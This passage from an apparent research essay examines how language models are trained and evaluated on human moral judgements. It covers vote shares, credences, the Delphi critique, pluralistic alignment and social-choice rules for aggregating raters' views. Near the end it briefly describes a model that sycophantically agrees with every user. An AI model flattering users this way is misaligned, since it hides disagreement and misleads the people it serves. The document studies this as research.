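*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) found a similar lack of variety in models' choices between two patients who need the same kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Across 14 scenarios, 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of models' answers, depending on the model.

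In a separate set of scenarios, models matched people when one patient was better placed in every respect, and over 90% of people typically agreed with each other in these cases. Models often departed from the human majority when considerations conflicted. For example, many models did not let a patient's child dependents outweigh a record of serious crimes, while people were more willing to do so.

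Dickerson and colleagues then added a third option, flipping a coin. Choosing it shows that a person hesitates between the two patients, which a vote share can't show. People used the option at a fairly steady rate in most scenarios, but models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it the most of the models, but still much less than people. Replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "I need more information" or similar wording affected a few models somewhat, but indecision remained rare.

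The researchers also fine-tuned four small open models on choices by 132 people, each of whom had judged 40 pairs of patients. They trained on 30 choices per person and tested on the other ten. The table shows how often Qwen-3-14B, the model that improved most, predicted a person's choice, with a simple decision tree for comparison.

| | Two options | Coin flip allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 58.0% | 45.2% |
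| After fine-tuning | 76.7% | 65.8% |
| Decision tree | 77.6% | 64.4% |

The models never flipped a coin before fine-tuning, but all of them did so fairly often afterwards. More than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and in more than 75% of the cases where the person flipped a coin, the models did not. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning made the models more indecisive but did not teach them when to be indecisive.

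This test may be too strict for a model of public opinion. Suppose people flip a coin a quarter of the time on every question. A model that also flips at random a quarter of the time would match the population exactly, yet it would miss 75% of individual people's flips, and in 75% of the cases where it flipped, the person would have chosen a patient. Comparing how often people and the model flip for each pair of patients would better test whether the model had learned which choices people find hard.

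### Asking for the share instead

Both studies measured the spread of a model's verdicts by asking the same question many times. A developer could instead ask once, "What share of people would find this acceptable?" The results can differ because the model is then predicting agreement, not giving its own verdict. A model might call reading the partner's messages wrong in all 32 answers and still estimate that only 60% of people would agree.

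A model's repeated answers also depend on settings unrelated to public opinion, such as *temperature*, which controls how strongly the model favours its most probable answer. If a model that answers in a single word outputs "wrong" 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, it will do so 69% of the time at 0.5 and every time at 0. Russo and colleagues found that every model they tested was further from the shares of people giving each verdict at a temperature of 0 than at 1.

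*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that adding morally irrelevant text to ambiguous scenarios changed models' probability of choosing an action by 10% to 21% on average. If human verdicts stay split in the same proportions while a model's answers shift this much, those answers are a poor estimate of the split.

The two questions are therefore worth comparing directly, and *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) comes close to doing so. The researchers gave six models scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. They asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, and whether the model itself would.

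When asked whether reporting an offender is right, every model had a typical "yes" rate above 90%. The models predicted that people would report much less often, especially when the offender was a friend or relative. Their own decisions were closer to what they called right than to what they expected people to do. The models can therefore make predictions about people that differ from their own verdicts. But the questions about people covered their behaviour, not their approval, and someone may approve of reporting a brother while knowing that few people would do it. The models also answered yes or no instead of estimating a share of people.

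In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models the agreement question from *Social Chemistry 101*. They used 400 rules, each of which Forbes and colleagues had given to 50 workers. With the answer options in a table, the best models were about half a step from the workers' most common answer on the five-step scale. The prompt format made a large difference. Llama-3.1-8B was about 0.8 steps away with the plain question and about 2.5 steps away when the prompt described each option.

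These results measure how closely models match people's predictions, but not whether the predictions are right. The workers' estimates also agreed with one another no better than chance, so their most common answer is a weak standard for comparison. Galarnyk and colleagues compared the models with only that answer, which leaves out the workers' disagreement.

Comparing averages can hide disagreement in the same way. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compares how people and models rate the character of someone who either reports wrongdoing or stays silent. In one comparison, people's and models' average ratings for the different responses correlated at 0.90 to 0.95. But a model can match an average of 4 on a seven-point scale without predicting whether everyone chose 4 or half chose 1 and half chose 7.

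The dilemmas that Russo and colleagues collected would allow a fairer test. A researcher could ask each model what share of people would find the act acceptable, then compare both this estimate and the model's repeated verdicts with the same human votes. The estimate would have a small advantage because it avoids the chance variation in repeated answers. On a 60/40 dilemma with 32 human verdicts, a perfect estimate would miss the observed share by about seven percentage points on average, while 32 model answers, each with the right probability of "acceptable", would miss it by about ten. Asking for several hundred answers would remove most of that advantage.

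### Training on all three labels

None of these studies trained models on all three kinds of label (vote shares, predicted agreement and credences) for the same moral scenarios. Lourie and colleagues trained on votes, Galarnyk and colleagues used human predictions only for testing, and the coin flips in the kidney study are at most a rough sign of low confidence. So differences between the studies' results could come from the scenarios, raters or models as easily as from the labels.

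A direct comparison would need two groups of raters from the same population. The first group would answer all three questions about every training scenario, and the researchers would train three copies of a model, one on each kind of answer. They would then test the models against the second group's votes on new scenarios. With many raters per item, the model trained on votes should do best, because the test consists of votes. With three or five raters per item, the result is less clear, because votes are noisy and predictions may be more accurate.

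The researchers would have to report results for contested and near-unanimous scenarios separately, since predictions that lean towards 50% could improve results on contested scenarios but worsen them on near-unanimous ones. They should also test the model trained on credences against something closer to what credences measure. For example, they could ask the second group to judge the same scenarios again a week later and check whether people changed their verdicts more often where the model's output was close to 50%. They would need raters' individual credences as well as the average, to tell whether an average near 50% came from hesitant raters or divided ones.

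## Whether the share who approve should stand in for a moral verdict

A model can learn to output 60% for "wrong" in the running scenario, which is useful to anyone who wants to know what people think of reading a partner's messages. A system that uses that number as its moral verdict goes further, because it condemns whatever most people condemn. Few researchers openly defend this use, but developers can easily adopt it by accident, because they often have no other number available when they need a moral judgement.

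### The case for using the share

Anyone who doubts the 60% vote share can check it by polling another hundred people, whereas they could only argue with the developers' own view of snooping. A vote share also shows how much people disagree. Russo and colleagues think this matters particularly for advice, because a person facing an ambiguous dilemma can benefit from seeing several points of view.

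An advantage of predicted agreement is that a rater can report a norm she rejects without misstating her own view. For example, a rater who sees nothing wrong with two men holding hands in the street can still record that most people in her town would object.

Using the share also lets people build a dataset without settling ethics first. Jiang and colleagues give this as one reason for training Delphi on many people's judgements of simple cases. Researchers who start from general principles have to decide which principles deserve consideration, and that takes a lot of moral judgement. Jiang and colleagues concede that complete neutrality may be impossible. A project that collects shares still has to choose the scenarios, the wording and the raters.

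### Popularity is not rightness

The best-known criticism of Delphi comes from Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, the published successor to *A Word on Machine Ethics*. They compare Delphi's method to a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. That worked because the ox had a single weight that could be measured. They call it a category error to treat morality as the same kind of question.

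Their examples are majority views that most readers will think are wrong. In parts of Europe, most people hold anti-Roma views, and a model trained on their judgements could inherit those views. Slavery in the 19th century and homophobia in the 20th were also widely accepted. They quote John Stuart Mill's remark that a belief nearly everyone holds in one age can look absurd in the next, and they see no reason to expect today's judgements to be an exception.

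Soft labels help a little with this problem. Suppose 90% of people in some past society approved of slavery. A 90/10 label would at least record the abolitionists' dissent. But a system that treated the share as a measure of rightness would still rate slavery 90% acceptable, and that rating would fall only after public approval fell.

Talat and colleagues also object to how such a system would reach its verdicts. Moral views change through debate, so people need a way to contest the norms that others apply to them. A model trained on recorded judgements follows the majority without letting anyone argue back, and Talat and colleagues call this "populism without democracy". The raters have no control over how the model uses their answers, and no particular person is accountable for its verdicts.

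Predicted agreement adds the raters' mistakes about the majority to the majority's own mistakes. The men surveyed in Riyadh, for example, underestimated support for women working outside the home. If women should be allowed to, a label made from the men's guesses is further from the right answer than one made from their votes. The two errors can also offset each other, as when raters underestimate how common a prejudice is, but they won't do so reliably. The risk is greatest when opinion has changed privately without anyone noticing, because the predictions then preserve a norm that most people have already dropped.

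### The reply from Delphi's developers

A later version of *Can Machines Learn Morality?* responds to the criticism. Delphi's developers compare the model to the World Values Survey, which has collected people's moral views since 1981 without endorsing them. They say that Delphi also describes opinion, and that they offer none of the further arguments needed to treat its answers as binding.

Delphi's developers also reject Talat and colleagues' argument that conflicting judgements are fine in a description of public opinion but can't be combined into a guide to conduct. They reply that a moral theory can start from inconsistent material, as long as the finished theory is consistent. Many philosophers use a method called *reflective equilibrium*, which starts from conflicting intuitions. They adjust general principles to fit their judgements about cases, and the judgements to fit the principles,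 until the two agree. The developers acknowledge that Delphi doesn't carry out this method.

The survey comparison would be more convincing if Delphi's answers read like survey results. The developers illustrate a descriptive claim with "people think abandoning babies is bad" and a prescriptive one with "abandoning babies is bad". Delphi's answers, such as "It's wrong", have the second form, with no population, date or share. A model that replied "about 60% of American adults would call this wrong" would fit the comparison much better. Talat and colleagues allow that a representative collection of judgements might help describe what people think. Soft labels therefore meet part of their criticism, as long as whoever uses the number also reports what it measures. Even then, reporting the number could change people's views. The developers note that people are more likely to say an act should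 be avoided if they believe that most others try to avoid it.

The developers take no side on whether moral facts exist. They mention that someone who believes in such facts could compare averaging moral judgements to averaging guesses about the number of marbles in a jar. But averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone shares, such as a common prejudice, so that person would still need a reason to trust the average.

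Delphi's developers accept that crowds share prejudices, and they follow John Rawls's later work in proposing that general principles of justice be used to correct the crowd's judgements. To test Delphi for bias, they combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's output contradicted 1.3% of the statements overall and 6.1% of those about socioeconomic groups. When the developers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall figure fell to 0.2%, so some of the contradictions may have reflected which rights people enjoy in practice.

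The developers counted every disagreement as bias. This seems reasonable, but it shows the limits of leaving ethics to the raters, because the developers needed a moral standard from somewhere else to call a common opinion a bias. They point out that the Declaration prohibits slavery and so excludes the opinions of people who support slavery.

### Whose verdicts count

Even researchers who only want to describe opinion must decide whose opinion to describe. In each of two hypothetical towns, 60% of people say it is wrong to read a partner's messages. Each town has a larger neighbourhood with 60% of the residents and a smaller one with 40%.

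| | Larger neighbourhood | Smaller neighbourhood | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed town | 60% "wrong" | 60% "wrong" | 60% "wrong" |
| Split town | 96% "wrong" | 6% "wrong" | 60% "wrong" |

In the mixed town, two neighbours picked at random disagree 48% of the time. In the split town, they disagree about 8% of the time in the larger neighbourhood and 11% in the smaller one. Almost everyone in the split town lives among people who agree with them, so a label of 60/40 describes neither neighbourhood.

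The choice of raters also matters far more in the split town. If a project recruits equal numbers from each neighbourhood, the share who say "wrong" is 51%. If only 30% of the raters come from the larger neighbourhood, the share is 33%, so the majority verdict changes even though every resident holds the same view as before. In the mixed town, the proportion of raters from each neighbourhood would not affect the expected share.

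Publishing a share for each group would solve the problem if researchers knew which groups to separate, but a town could be divided by a trait or opinion that nobody thought to record. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that demographic details explain only part of the disagreement between raters. In one study of hate speech, race helped to predict people's ratings, but gender and education did not. People's opinions about whether toxic content online is a problem helped a great deal.

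Fleisig and colleagues also question whether everyone's answer should count equally, since people differ in how much they know about a situation and how much it affects them. Suppose raters judge whether it is wrong to park for five minutes across a lowered kerb. Wheelchair users make up 5% of the public, and 90% of them say it is wrong, compared with 40% of everyone else. The overall share is 42.5%, so the majority verdict is "acceptable". Even if every wheelchair user said "wrong", the share would rise by only half a percentage point. A rater who uses a wheelchair may look like an outlier because she knows more than the others. Giving her answer extra weight could be right, but deciding to do so is the kind of moral judgement that using the share was supposed to avoid. On abortion, people also disagree about who the affected parties are.

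The raters may not belong to the relevant population. Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Discipline and Label* that most data annotation workers live in the Global South, while many of the systems they help build make decisions about people in richer Western countries. Clients set the categories, which workers can seldom challenge. These workers may also have little basis for predicting how people in those Western countries would judge an act.

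The same raters can also give different answers depending on what they think the labels are for. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which annotators were less willing to say that a rule had been broken than to say that the facts that made up a violation were present, perhaps because they were thinking of the penalty. The share who approve in a study of opinion may therefore be a poor guide for a system that punishes people.

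### Acting on a label of 0.60

If a user asks an AI assistant to search a partner's messages for signs of cheating, and the label for "wrong" is 0.60, the assistant's response should depend on where that number came from.

The 0.60 could be the credence of one unsure judge. She thinks that searching is fine if the couple have agreed to read each other's messages and wrong if they haven't, and she puts the chance that they haven't at 60%. In this example, a wrongful search does 10 units of harm and a needless refusal does 2. Asking about the agreement does 0.5 units of harm through delay and always gets a true answer. In a second request, the credence is also 0.60, but the partner hasn't come home and the user wants to find out where they are. Here a wrongful search does 1 unit of harm and a needless refusal does 10. The table gives the expected harm of each policy.

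| Policy | Suspected cheating | Partner hasn't come home |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the likelier verdict and refuse | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| Sample in proportion, refusing 60% of the time | 2.88 | 2.64 |
| Ask about the agreement first | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weigh the stakes without asking | 0.80 (refuse) | 0.60 (search) |

Asking is best in both cases because it takes little effort and settles the matter. If the assistant can't ask, it should weigh how bad each mistake would be. At a credence of 0.60 that searching is wrong, searching is better only if a needless refusal would be more than 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful search. Following the likelier verdict ignores this comparison and does badly in the second case. Sampling never beats the better of searching and refusing, because its expected loss is an average of theirs. It also matches the correct verdict only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4),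 compared with 60% for always choosing the likelier one.

Now suppose the 0.60 comes from a hundred raters who all know that the couple have no such agreement. Sixty say suspicion doesn't excuse the search, and forty say it does. Asking about the agreement wouldn't help, since the raters already know the answer, and asking more raters would probably produce another 60/40 split. The calculation in the table no longer works either, because it multiplied the harm of a wrongful search by the chance that the search was wrong, and 0.60 is now the share of raters who disapprove. Treating that share as a probability would require a reason to think votes track the moral truth.

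If the user only wants advice, the assistant can decline to give a verdict, say that people are divided, and give the reasons on each side. If the user wants it to act, it can't stay neutral, because if it declines to search, it has in practice sided with the sixty. To decide, it needs a principle that isn't in the label, such as that nobody should lose her privacy because of a vote in which she had no say.

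Sampling is easier to justify when the public is divided than when a judge is unsure. If the same two camps disagree about ten matters, majority rule gives the larger camp its way all ten times, while sampling gives the smaller camp its way about four times. But with sampling, two users with identical requests can get opposite treatment. Sampling also spreads rare views widely. If a million users asked whether they could post a partner's private messages for a laugh, and the assistant sampled from the 98/2 split, it would tell about 20,000 of them that this was acceptable.

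A developer therefore needs the raters' individual answers before choosing a policy, because the average alone doesn't distinguish these situations.

### What a model should reproduce

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways for a model to reflect a range of views.

A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. This is the natural aim for a model trained on vote shares, and it suits researchers who want to simulate a population or try out a survey before running it. Sorensen and colleagues found that standard alignment training usually makes models less distributionally pluralistic. On a set of international survey questions, the distance between the answers of Google's Gemma model and those of Americans rose from 0.36 before this training to 0.52 after it, where zero means identical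 distributions. The model is from 2024, so the figures may not describe current models.

The main difficulty is that a model like this repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that distributions of opinion change over time and partly reflect inequality, so copying them can reproduce the exclusion of some groups. It warns that the result can look neutral while hiding how people came to hold those opinions.

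An *Overton pluralistic* model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. For the partner's messages, such a model would explain both verdicts, which encourages the user to think the question through. But somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a window that is too wide makes bad views look respectable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers could set a minimum level of public support, which would make the choice depend on popularity again. With a minimum of 10%, the model would present both answers to the 60/40 item and only one to the 98/2 item, as most people would want. But in a society where only 5% of people opposed slavery, the same rule would exclude the abolitionists' view. Their definition offers a way around this, because an answer can also count as reasonable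 if there is some evidence for it.

A *steerably pluralistic* model answers from whatever perspective the user or developer specifies, such as a religion or a school of philosophy. It can serve people who don't share the views of the majority or of the developers. In the split town, it could give each neighbourhood's answer accurately. But developers have to decide which perspectives to allow, and a broad category can turn into a stereotype. Naming a group also doesn't settle the answer when its members disagree.

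*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) objects that all three definitions concern a model's whole set of responses, while each user sees only her own conversation. Suppose a hundred users ask about the partner's messages, and sixty think snooping is wrong while forty don't. A model that agrees with every user will say "wrong" sixty times and "acceptable" forty times. Its answers match public opinion exactly, but no user has encountered a different view. The paper instead proposes testing whether a model keeps disagreement visible when a user pushes back. This addresses a real gap, but a model could also pass by contradicting people who are right, so we still need to decide which disagreements are worth keeping.

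Others doubt that reproducing opinion is the right aim. *Position* (2026) argues for aligning AI to people's aspirations and not their flaws. It accepts the pluralists' case against a single averaged target but puts more weight on constraints. It also describes a 2025 proposal to replace preference matching with standards that everyone with a stake negotiates. People often accept rules that differ from their first preferences, and they have more reason to respect a rule they helped to make. But not everyone can take part in the negotiation, and the parties may never agree about cases like the partner's messages.

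Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. They found that the evaluations focus mainly on matching human judgements in curated scenarios, and they warn that this may not measure the moral reasoning that models need in real use. A model could learn that 60% of people object to snooping without learning why, and then misjudge a new case where the usual reasons don't apply.

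### Choosing a rule openly

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) draws on *social choice*, the theory of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. It argues that representing people's differences doesn't determine what a system should do about them. A system could weight groups by size, weight them equally, seek consensus, help whoever is worst off or choose at random, and each option expresses a different moral priority.

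Suppose the hundred raters score two possible replies to the user from 1 to 10. One reply says that snooping is wrong. The sixty who agree give it 9 and the other forty give it 2. The second reply explains why people disagree, and everyone gives it 6.

| Rule | "It's wrong" | "People disagree, and here is why" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 60 votes | 40 votes | "It's wrong" |
| Average score | 6.2 | 6.0 | "It's wrong" |
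| Geometric mean | 4.9 | 6.0 | "People disagree" |
| Lowest score | 2 | 6 | "People disagree" |

The last three rules belong to one family, which Sorensen and colleagues recommend for making such trade-offs explicit. If u is a rater's score and n is the number of raters, the value of a reply is

( (1/n) × Σ u^(1 − α) )^(1/(1 − α)).

The number α sets how heavily the rule penalizes inequality. At zero the formula gives the ordinary average, as α approaches 1 it gives the geometric mean, and as α grows without limit it gives the lowest score. In this example, the winner changes at an α just under 0.2, so even mild concern for the forty changes the reply.

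Each rule has a weakness. A majority can outvote the same minority every time. With averages, people gain by exaggerating. If the forty lowered their score for "It's wrong" from 2 to 1, its average would fall to 5.8 and they would get the reply they prefer. The lowest-score rule gives every rater almost a veto. If one of the sixty gave the second reply a 1, "It's wrong" would win. All the rules except majority vote also assume that one person's 6 means the same as another's.

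A 60/40 soft label contains enough information for majority vote or random choice, but the other three rules require a measure of how strongly people feel. Researchers who might use those rules have to collect scores as well as verdicts.

The best argument for an explicit rule is that a system that gives only one output already follows some rule. A developer who trains a model on vote shares and has it give its most probable answer has adopted majority rule, perhaps without noticing. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* asks researchers to report which views a system excludes, who made that decision, and whether it suppresses some groups more than others. Such reporting partly answers Talat and colleagues, because people can contest a rule once they know what it is.

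The main difficulty is that choosing the rule is itself a moral decision, and putting it to a vote would require another rule for counting the votes. The paper suggests that for high-stakes uses, the public or institutions may need to approve both the rule and the limits on it, and that good predictions alone may not justify them.
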